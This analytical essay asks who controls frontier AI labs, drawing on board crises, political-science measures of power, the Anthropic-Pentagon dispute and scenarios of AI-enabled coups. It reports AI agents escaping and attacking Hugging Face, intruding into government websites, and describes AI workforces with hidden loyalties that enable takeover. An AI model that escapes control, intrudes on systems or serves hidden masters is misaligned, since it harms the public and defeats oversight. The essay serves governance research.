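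A committee can refuse only what it knows about. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that this committee of part-time directors has its own staff to help it supervise the company. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the escaped agents before the attack on Hugging Face. When a release is blocked, it can be just as unclear to outsiders who blocked it. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, they learned that the model had fallen short in safety tests, but not whose objection had been decisive.

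Anthropic's trust would not be on the list of those who decide on a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They influence a release mainly through the directors they have chosen. The trust belongs on the list for replacing the chief executive, but its position may be weaker than its four board seats suggest. Anthropic's employees have a class of shares with votes on a few limited matters, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

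### Why supporters stay loyal

Dictators also depend on people who could refuse but rarely do. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues explained this by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, *S*, is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and could become one of the leader's supporters. The winning coalition, *W*, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in charge.

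A supporter who helps a challenger win may not get a place in the challenger's coalition. The challenger needs only *W* people out of *S*, so if all *S* are equally likely to be chosen, each person's chance of a place is *W*/*S*. When this fraction is small, supporters have a lot to lose by switching sides.

Suppose *S* is 1,000 and any leader has $10 million a year to divide among the coalition.

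| | *W* = 100 | *W* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each supporter's reward | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Chance of a place under a challenger | 10% | 1% |
| Expected reward after switching | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss from switching | $90,000 | $990,000 |

A member of either coalition would gain the same by switching, but a member of the smaller one would give up eleven times as much. The smaller coalition's leader could cut rewards a long way and keep the difference before anyone had a reason to leave. In a larger coalition, each member's private reward is smaller, and policies that benefit everybody become a comparatively cheap way to keep support. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use this to explain why democracies, where *W* is large, tend to provide more public goods than dictatorships.

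The theory only partly fits labs. For the questions that Anthropic's founders settle with their joint share, *S* is seven and *W* is four. A founder who changed sides would have a good chance of joining the new majority, so the theory predicts little loyalty. If the founders stay together, it is probably because they trust one another or believe the same things.

The theory also assumes that a leader can replace one supporter with another from the selectorate. An autocrat can usually find another loyal minister, but a lab may not be able to find another person who knows how to train its next model. Such a person can be disloyal with less risk of being replaced. If AI could do that person's work, the leader would need a smaller coalition.

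### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI has already had an open conflict over who was in charge. In November 2023 the board of its non-profit controlled the company and had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

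On Friday, November 17, the other four directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. A majority of the six-member board required four votes, so a single refusal would have kept Altman in his job. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

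On Monday, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. About 500 people signed at first, and eventually 738 of roughly 770 did, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. D'Angelo was the only member of the old board who stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

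The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their vote. But without him, the company would soon have had almost no employees. Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave believable, because they could continue the same work there under Altman. An investigator who listed only formal rights would have left out both the staff and Microsoft, and would have predicted Tuesday's outcome wrongly.

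Although 96% of employees signed the letter, it is weaker evidence than it seems that OpenAI was an extended agent of Altman all along. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to survive the company's collapse, so they had a good reason to sign even if they cared nothing for Altman's plans. Altman also had to make concessions, returning without a board seat and accepting an investigation of his conduct. He rejoined the board only in March 2024, after the investigators had found that his behaviour did not require his removal.

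Musk later tried to remove Altman through the courts. In May 2026, a judge dismissed the case after a jury found that Musk had sued too late.

### How much research staff can decide

Some observers think the crisis revealed who runs the labs. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that power rests more with the people who build the technology than with the chief executives, because so few people can build it. One technologist told the venture capitalist that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown. The best researchers could earn $5 million a year or more, and those who were unhappy could start a competitor, as the founders of Anthropic did when they left OpenAI.

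The essay also admits that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone, because the leaders control budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars for a single model. Those who resign in protest make room for others, often with similar ideas. Researchers therefore have most of their power as a group, and only if they agree. In November 2023 they agreed to bring back their boss. Agreeing to stop him would have been harder, because fewer of them would have gained from it and no company had offered to hire them all if they did.

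In 2018, Google's staff stopped their managers from continuing work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it, some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, cites the case as evidence that AI workers can influence international politics, because skilled people are scarce and share a culture. But Reis also cites signs that AI companies now take on more military work with less resistance from their staff. In 2024, Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract.

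Staff influence varies with the decision and the job market. It is strongest when nearly everyone at the lab agrees and can leave together, and probably weak when a single release worries only a minority. Employees' shares at Anthropic are unusual because they give staff some formal power over a few questions without the need to threaten to leave.

### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

The chipmaker Nvidia lost its leader, Jensen Huang, for eleven days in November 2026. He had run the company since co-founding it in 1993. Unlike Musk or Zuckerberg, he had no special voting shares, and he owned less than 4% of the company.

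On Sunday, November 8, Nvidia's board said it would investigate Huang's relationship with a technology executive whom US officials reportedly believed to be a Chinese spy, an allegation that Huang disputes. Four days later, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director. According to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026), finance chief Colette Kress took over temporarily and the board appointed its first chair, Harvey Jones. On November 23, the board reinstated Huang, citing input from the US government and saying his return posed no risk to national security. NPR reported that President Trump claimed credit.

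Share prices offer a rough measure of how much investors thought Huang mattered. Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026) cites reports that Nvidia's stock fell 12% or 14% when trading opened on the day he resigned, but it was down only about 4% by midday. That is a loss of about $160 billion for a company worth around $4 trillion. Some of the loss must reflect the scandal itself, including the risk of tighter export controls, and would have happened even if investors had thought Kress just as capable.

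We also can't tell from the eleven days whether Nvidia would have behaved differently without Huang. Chip designs take years and customers order many months ahead, so most of what the company did under Kress followed from decisions made under Huang. The episode is more useful for compiling the list of people who can stop a decision. If Nvidia's directors would not have reinstated Huang against the government's wishes, the government had a veto over who ran the company, even though it had no controlling stake or board seat. Trump's claim is weak evidence of that veto, because presidents like to take credit. The board's own reference to the government is better evidence.

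### Whether another leader would have chosen differently

Most leadership changes are poor evidence of whether leaders matter, because companies and countries tend to change leaders when things are already going badly.

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders since the Second World War who had died in office from illness or accident, so that the timing had little to do with the economy. Growth changed more around these deaths than between other periods, which suggests that leaders affect it. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average, a level about one leader in six would exceed, adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. That would make a country about 16% richer after ten years than it would otherwise have been. The effect came from autocracies, and they found no clear effect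 in democracies, where other institutions limit what a leader can do.

Research on companies has produced less agreement. Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor (1972) followed 167 large American companies over 20 years and estimated how much of the variation in their results was associated with the year, the industry, the company and its leader. The leader accounted for 14.5% of the variation in profit margins, much less than the industry or the company did. Alison Mackey (2008), using newer data and a different method, attributed about 29% of the variation in company profitability to the chief executive.

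Markus Fitza objected in 2014 that much of this "CEO effect" is chance. If profits were pure luck and every chief executive served for five years, some would still have better five-year averages than others, just as some people get more heads in five tosses of a coin. The variance of a five-year average would be a fifth of the variance of a single year, so a researcher who credited each chief executive with the average would attribute about 20% of the variation to people who had no effect. After allowing for chance, Fitza concluded that the real effect was only about 4% or 5%. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that he had corrected too much and that a different statistical method gives an effect well above chance, but Fitza did not accept this.

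Settling how much chief executives affect profits would not show how much a lab's chief executive affects safety, which matters most. Two chief executives could make opposite decisions about releasing a dangerous model and still earn similar profits, so the choice of chief executive could greatly affect safety while barely changing profits.

Comparing labs that faced the same choice is more direct. Anthropic got into a dispute with the Pentagon over safeguards on military use, while OpenAI has a contract with it. If the two were offered similar terms, competition alone can't explain why one accepted and the other resisted. But the labs differ in their staff, customers and charters, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference was due to Amodei and Altman.

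### Narrow limits or founders who decide

In *What Kind of Thing is Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), the writer Tom Slee doubts that chief executives decide very much. He argues that the example of Steve Jobs has misled people into seeing a corporation as an extension of its leader. Most chief executives, he writes, have little room for manoeuvre, and complaints from big customers take up a good part of their working day. In his account, competing groups share power inside a large company, which acts much like an ant colony, with no one in charge of the whole.

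Those who think founders decide can cite company charters. Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg has to fear dismissal, and such arrangements are becoming more common. According to figures that Lichtenberg takes from the finance professor Jay Ritter, 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Ritter also found that technology companies with more than one class did better than comparable stocks in their first three years. That doesn't show that founders' control helped them, since the founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand it.

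Slee is probably right about most chief executives, but the heads of the leading labs are not typical. Several founded the companies they run, and Jones and Olken's results suggest that individuals matter most where nobody can easily stop them. So Musk's personality probably explains more of what SpaceXAI does than Altman's explains of what OpenAI does, because at OpenAI a committee has delayed releases and the staff once decided who would lead.

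A founder who cannot be dismissed still faces everything else that limits a company. Axios reported that Anthropic was paying its rival SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute. That is $3.75 billion a quarter, and SpaceX had just lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Musk could have refused the contract and no one could have overruled him, but a hired manager with the same losses and spare chips would very likely have signed it too.

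## Measuring power between labs and governments

Nobody inside SpaceX can overrule Elon Musk, but a government might be able to. In late 2026, two observers reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether the American labs or their government was stronger. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, wrote that authority over AI models had gone to the labs. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, described government checks on unreleased models that were "like a secret regulatory regime". Both may be partly right, because different measures of power capture different things.

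### How much difference a request makes

The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed the best-known measure of power in *The Concept of Power* (1957). He measured A's power over B as the chance that B does something if A asks, minus the chance that B does it if A doesn't.

Suppose a government asks a lab to delay a model by a month. The lab will agree with probability 0.6, and would have delayed the model anyway with probability 0.1. The government's power over the lab on this question is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The table adds two other invented requests to the same lab.

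| Request | Chance if the government asks | Chance if it doesn't | Dahl's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a model by a month | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Publish a safety report | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Drop a restriction that the lab has defended in public | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

The government has little influence over safety reports, even though the lab agrees to those requests most often, because the lab would nearly always have published the report anyway. If a request never stops the lab from doing something it would otherwise have done, the chance that a published report was due to the request is 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. For a delayed model it is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. In the last row, the request makes the lab less likely to comply, perhaps because it doesn't want customers to see it give in.

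Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding cars to drive on the right. The drivers would do as he said, but he would have no power over them because they would have driven on the right anyway. He met a similar problem when he ranked American senators by influence, because a senator who predicts the outcome of a vote and joins the winning side looks powerful without changing anyone's mind.

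Dahl's measure is the right one when somebody has made a specific request and outsiders know the response. The result can differ by subject even for the same two parties, so a single figure for "the government's power over the labs" would mean little. The measure also ignores what a party must give up to use its power. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1962 that if two threats have the same effect, the one that takes a greater sacrifice to carry out gives less power. In this sense, a government that can get its way only by seizing a company has less power over it than one that needs only to make a phone call.

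### Power over what people discuss and want

Some of the most powerful actors get what they want without having to ask for it. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that an actor can also have power by keeping a subject off the agenda. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes counted this as a second form of power, after the open contests that Dahl studied, and added a third, influence over what people want.

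Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's comparison of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to U.S. Steel, which had built Gary and dominated its economy. Local politicians expected the company to object and mostly left the subject alone, so it seldom had to argue against a law, and there were very few requests or refusals to observe.

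This approach suits cases where conflict seems oddly absent, but it is easy to abuse. Someone who thinks the public has been led to want the wrong thing needs evidence of what people would otherwise want, and may substitute their own opinion instead. Crenson had some such evidence from a neighbouring city, but AI policy rarely offers so close a comparison.

PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators thought the two labs were using their warnings to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules. If so, the labs influenced what counts as adequate safety before any legislator proposed a standard. But a lab that sincerely believed its technology was dangerous would give the same warnings, which could have the same effect on the agenda.

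Political scientists who study companies have turned Lukes's three faces into instrumental, structural and discursive power. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) applies this division to AI. The table gives some of its examples.

| Kind of power | How it works | Government example | Company example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Using resources directly to influence someone | Autonomous weapons | Lobbying politicians |
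| Structural | Holding a position that others depend on | Restricting China's access to advanced chips | Owning scarce computing capacity |
| Discursive | Shaping what people want or consider normal | Propaganda tailored to each reader | Making constant surveillance of a neighbourhood seem ordinary |

Srivastava and Bullock point out that the first two kinds of power often leave material traces, such as spending or market share, whereas a company's influence on people's preferences is much harder to detect. Their division doesn't measure how much power an actor has, so it can't be used to determine which of two actors is stronger. It is more useful for checking what an observer has left out. For instance, someone who has counted only chips and data centres still has to look at lobbying and public opinion.

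They also doubt that technology companies will replace states. They expect the two to cooperate and fight at the same time, because governments try to control AI systems while depending on private ones for their own work.

### Power as a range of options

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a mathematical measure of power based on how well an agent could do from its present situation, averaged over many goals it might have. An agent with money and free time scores highly because it could do well at almost anything.

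Suppose an actor has *n* independent options, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1, and can pick the best. If the values are plotted as points on a line from 0 to 1, they divide it into *n* + 1 gaps with an average length of 1/(*n* + 1). The best option is on average one gap below 1, so its expected value is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.5 for one option and 0.9 for nine.

The full definition covers decisions that unfold over time:

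POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × the average over goals of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from situation *s*, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The fraction in front turns the total into something like an average per step. If the actor in the example makes one choice and keeps the result forever, the formula gives exactly *n*/(*n* + 1).

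Under this measure, an extra option matters most to someone who has few. A ministry's score falls from 0.67 to 0.5 if it loses one of two equally promising AI suppliers, but only from 0.83 to 0.8 if it loses one of five. The options have to be independent, however. If all five suppliers would refuse the same request, the ministry has no more choice for that request than if it had one supplier.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), notes that an agent's measured power depends on which goals are averaged and how each is weighted. A lab that could build any of a hundred products scores high if all of them count equally, but it might score low if the only goal counted were getting a law through Congress.

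The simple version also leaves out opponents. Suppose the lab has nine options, and a hostile government can see which one the lab prefers and block it. The lab gets its second-best option, worth 0.8 on average. If the government can block eight of the nine, the lab is left with the worst, worth 0.1. An opponent who can block the best *k* of *n* options reduces the expected value to (*n* − *k*)/(*n* + 1). Counting the lab's options while ignoring the government would give 0.9 in every case.

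Turner's measure can also give two actors high scores for power over a decision that only one of them can win. A president and a chief executive, for example, might each be able to set a model's release date if the other did nothing. The measure is therefore best for assessing what an actor can do when nobody interferes, such as a lab's freedom to choose its research. Measuring power over an opponent requires knowing what the opponent can block.

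### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began negotiating with Anthropic over a new use of its model Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

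On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

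Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On March 26 the California court granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the government's measures. On August 27 it ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the label had no proper basis in the law Hegseth had used. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

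Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and lost its Pentagon contracts, including an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon lost a product that Hegseth had credited with "exquisite capabilities", and it didn't get Anthropic to allow the two uses. The government also retreated on contractors. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, government lawyers told the California court that defence contractors could use Claude for other work and, in some circumstances, to write software for a military system.

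Government agencies also differed in how they treated Anthropic. The California court found that some of the agencies Anthropic had sued had taken no relevant action against it, or only interim measures. By August the government was discussing joint work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, in several sensitive areas. Yet in September the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

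On Dahl's measure, the Pentagon seems to have had some power over the restrictions Anthropic dropped and little over the two it kept. But Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were already looser than those for ordinary customers, so it might have relaxed them further without an ultimatum. Nobody outside knows whether the Pentagon would have used Claude for either of the two purposes Anthropic still refused to allow. If it would not have, the refusal did Anthropic a lot of harm without changing what the military did. If another lab now does the same work, the refusal only changed the supplier.

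The effect on other labs may have been larger. The California court concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. A lab that watched this and then signed without complaint may have yielded to a threat that nobody made to it directly, as Gary's politicians did with U.S. Steel, or it may have been happy to sign all along. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, but he said this before he had punished anyone for raising them.

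Anthropic had less power over the Pentagon than the word "veto" suggests. Its restrictions existed only in the contract. It had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. Its strongest defence against the Pentagon came from a federal court, another part of the state.

### The White House commitment of September 29

Seven months after Trump's order, Amodei signed an agreement with him at the White House. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Musk (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

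In a voluntary pact with Trump, AI companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also lists protections against AI systems gaining unauthorized access. According to the pact's text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". Trump called the pact "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to watch over the industry.

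The labs agreed to disclose some information about how they work, but only to auditors they choose and to their own boards. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the reports. The government endorsed the labs and, for now, made no demands it could enforce. Görgen sees this as a victory for the companies.

Treating "the labs" as one side may be too simple, because not all of them wanted to be left alone. By Görgen's own account, Amodei had brought the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks the day before. Trump had already turned down the labs' calls for regulation. A voluntary accord was a partial defeat for a lab that wanted binding rules on everyone, but a good result for a lab that feared such rules.

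The signatures are poor evidence of Trump's power over the labs, because the labs might have done what they promised anyway, just as the cars on Dahl's street would have. OpenAI, for example, already had a safety committee linked to its board, so its promise on that point was close to its existing practice. Stronger evidence would be a signatory hiring its first outside auditor soon after signing, while a similar company that had signed nothing did not hire one. To credit the labs with preventing a law, one would also need to know whether Congress would otherwise have passed one.

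There is more to examine here under Lukes's approach than under Dahl's. The accord focused on audits and left out licences, fines and a public regulator. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also been planning their own standards body since July, and that it would help define how labs report incidents. Rules about what counts as an incident affect which failures reach public debate.

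On the same day, the president also used his influence over language by ordering federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Görgen reads the order as giving the new term the same legal meaning as the old one, so any effect would come from how people think about the technology. There is no evidence of such an effect yet.

### The reported request to pause cryptography research

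According to reports in early December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked AI labs to pause research into weaknesses in encryption. VandeHei writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress in the relevant mathematics, that the administration then asked them to pause, and that it is "unclear if all did". Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

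Anthropic and OpenAI replied on December 5 with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). The two labs said they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They announced no pause and defended testing models for this ability, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things.

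*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the reply as coordinated with the administration. The White House shared it online, alongside a statement in which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, held the companies to their promises in the September accord. An official who wants something from a company can therefore quote its voluntary promises later. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

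In this case, outsiders can't be sure what the government asked for. The labs clearly accepted secrecy and some consultation, but the statement is consistent with their having refused to pause, paused part of the work, or paused and agreed not to mention it. The secrecy isn't good evidence that they yielded to the government either. A company that has found a weakness in the world's encryption has its own reasons to keep the method quiet, including protecting its systems and avoiding lawsuits. If the chance of secrecy was already 0.9 without a request, the government's request could have raised it by at most 0.1.

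According to VandeHei, the labs' reports also changed what the government did, leading the NSA to warn the public sooner than even the companies expected. Under Dahl's formula, this is power over the NSA, because the agency did something it would not otherwise have done at that time. But the labs supplied information that served the NSA's existing purpose, which is different from making it act against its wishes. They would have more power to do that if the NSA couldn't check their reports and had to act on whatever they chose to tell it.

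VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. If that is right, counts of public disputes underestimate the government's power, because these successes were kept secret. The claim comes from a single report that doesn't name the models, so it is weak evidence on its own.

The NSA is part of the Department of Defense. It was working closely with Anthropic on one of the country's most sensitive secrets while another part of the department was treating the company as a risk to its supply chain.

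### Whether a company could overpower a state

In each of these contests, the labs had competitors of similar ability. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra considers what would happen if a lab had no such competitors. She argues that societies will need AI to defend themselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. At present OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are within a few months of one another, so a government can turn to a rival. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous difference in ability.

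How much power a lead gives a lab depends almost entirely on how fast capability is growing. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of its rival. If capability scores double every year, the leading lab's score is about 19% higher. If they double every month, it is eight times as high. In the first case, a ministry that fell out with the leading lab could switch to the rival's product and hardly notice the difference. In the second, the rival's AI might be useless as a defence.

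Cotra thinks there is a good chance of a fast acceleration in AI development, in which a small lead grows very large. Cotra describes two ways the leading company could then have power over the state. The army and police might come to depend on the company's AI, which could have been trained to be loyal to the company or its chief executive. Or the company might keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military. Cotra says the details depend heavily on how quickly the acceleration happens.

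A reader named Linch commented on the essay that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely, with the executive branch controlling when labs release models and what goals they train into them. Linch didn't find this reassuring, because it would concentrate power in a different place.

The events of 2026 mostly support Linch's reply, at least for now. Hegseth had already threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its product. The government also went from an ultimatum to a ban in three days, while the California court took about a month to grant its injunction and six months to give judgment. If capability were doubling every month, it would have doubled before the injunction and grown 64-fold before the judgment. A president who seized a lab could gain a valuable head start even if a court acted quickly.

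But a government has to know that it needs to act. In the cryptography case the labs volunteered what they had found, which a company planning to challenge the state would not do. Even a well-meaning lab may fail to report a problem because it hasn't noticed it. Görgen recounts that OpenAI missed its agents' intrusions into websites of the US Commerce Department and the financial regulator, and that outside researchers found them.

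The government's advantage could also disappear. The Pentagon had other suppliers, so banning Anthropic meant giving up only one of several options, in Turner's terms. A military that relied on a single company's AI for its defence would have one option, and trying to seize that company might leave it with none. Nationalisation is therefore more plausible before one lab is far ahead of the others than afterwards. Cotra's scenario requires fast progress and a government that hesitates while it still has alternatives.

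To prevent it, Cotra suggests requiring labs to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with an outside body checking both. The second rule would also give some protection in Linch's scenario, since a model that put the law first should refuse an illegal order from a president as well as from a chief executive. The first rule is harder to reconcile with December's events, because Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in encryption with unreleased models, and selling those models to everyone could have given attackers the same ability. If the labs sold only a version with stronger safeguards, they would keep part of the advantage the rule is meant to remove.

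## Judging how AI workforces extend a leader's reach

Presidents and chief executives still rely on people, who can refuse, delay, resign or talk to journalists. An AI workforce, meaning many copies of AI systems that do the work of employees, officials or soldiers, might do none of these things. In Cotra's scenario, an army comes to depend on a company's AI, which does work that commanders now need soldiers for. A leader with such a workforce would be much closer to being an extended agent than Altman or any president is now.

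### Why rulers need people who can refuse

On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the building, which Yoon denied. Many soldiers held back, 190 lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the quick vote was possible partly because soldiers and police had carried out their orders passively.

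*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that even dictators rely on supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that dissatisfied supporters can abandon or overthrow them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. If AI that follows the dictator's commands could do these jobs, the dictator would no longer need those supporters.

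Researchers often model a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer wants to join only if enough others will. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post by a member of the research group EuroSafeAI, uses this model to explain how democracies prevent coups. Democracies rely on widely accepted legitimacy, professional norms and having many people who can refuse, but these work only against plotters who need a lot of help. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a small group uses highly advanced AI instead of many conspirators.

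Refusal can also protect a country from a mistake. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw his warning system report incoming American missiles, judged that it was malfunctioning and told his superiors. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems in control of dangerous weapons could leave room for human disobedience. The paper suggests that each country might want its adversaries to keep people in charge of their weapons, even if it doesn't trust those people, because a machine that pursued military goals without compassion could be worse.

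But officials can also stall a law that voters chose, and engineers can resist a delay that their lab's safety committee wants. Replacing such people with AI can therefore strengthen or weaken a democracy, depending on which orders they used to refuse.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power over a country. The simplest is an AI workforce openly loyal to the head of an institution. For example, a president could replace officers and officials with AI systems that take orders only from the president. Since armies normally obey their commanders, each replacement might pass for ordinary modernisation.

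AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, seeming to serve the ministry or company that bought them while serving somebody else, who might not hold any office. An investigator who listed everyone able to stop a decision in that organization would then leave out the most important person.

Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. If everyone else had much weaker ones, these systems would only need to obey their users, without any special loyalty.

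| Mechanism | Who could use it most easily | What it depends on | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | A head of state or chief executive | Authority to decide whose orders the AI follows | Contracts and written rules about whose orders count |
| Hidden loyalty | Someone with influence over how a lab trains its models | Nobody finding out | Independent tests, and records of who changed the model |
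| Exclusive access | The leaders of a lab, or a government that works with one | A long lead over everyone else | Whether rivals have models of similar ability |

Power can also shift without anyone planning it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a scenario in which a government comes to depend on a company's AI for critical operations, and political power gradually moves to whoever controls that AI. The company might start by giving the government better advice than its own officials could. According to the EuroSafeAI post, automation would shift power away from ordinary people even if no company had a decisive lead, because the owners of the machines would need fewer workers.

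### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose an order succeeds only if 20 military units all carry it out, and each does so with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the units are instead copies of one AI model that always decide alike, the chance is 90%, because they all comply whenever one does.

Each copy is just as likely to refuse as each human unit was, but the copies all refuse together, so in the other 10% of cases the leader has no units. Whether this helps the leader depends on how many units the order needs.

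| Units that must comply | 20 independent units | 20 copies that decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 12% | 90% |
| At least 18 | 68% | 90% |
| At least 16 | 96% | 90% |

A leader who can manage with 16 units is better off with people, but only for orders that most people would follow. Suppose an order is so outrageous that each unit has a 30% chance of obeying it, and the leader needs half of them to obey. The chance of success is about 5% if the units decide independently, but 30% if they are copies that all decide the same way. Copies therefore help a leader most with orders that most people would refuse, such as those a coup requires.

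Real soldiers don't decide independently. They have had similar training and they watch one another, so one unit's refusal or obedience may encourage others to do the same. If soldiers tend to follow one another, the chance that all 20 comply is between 12% and 90%. Copies of an AI model don't always decide alike, because they may receive different information and their outputs vary at random. During the attack on Hugging Face, at least one of OpenAI's agents refused to take part while hundreds of others joined in.

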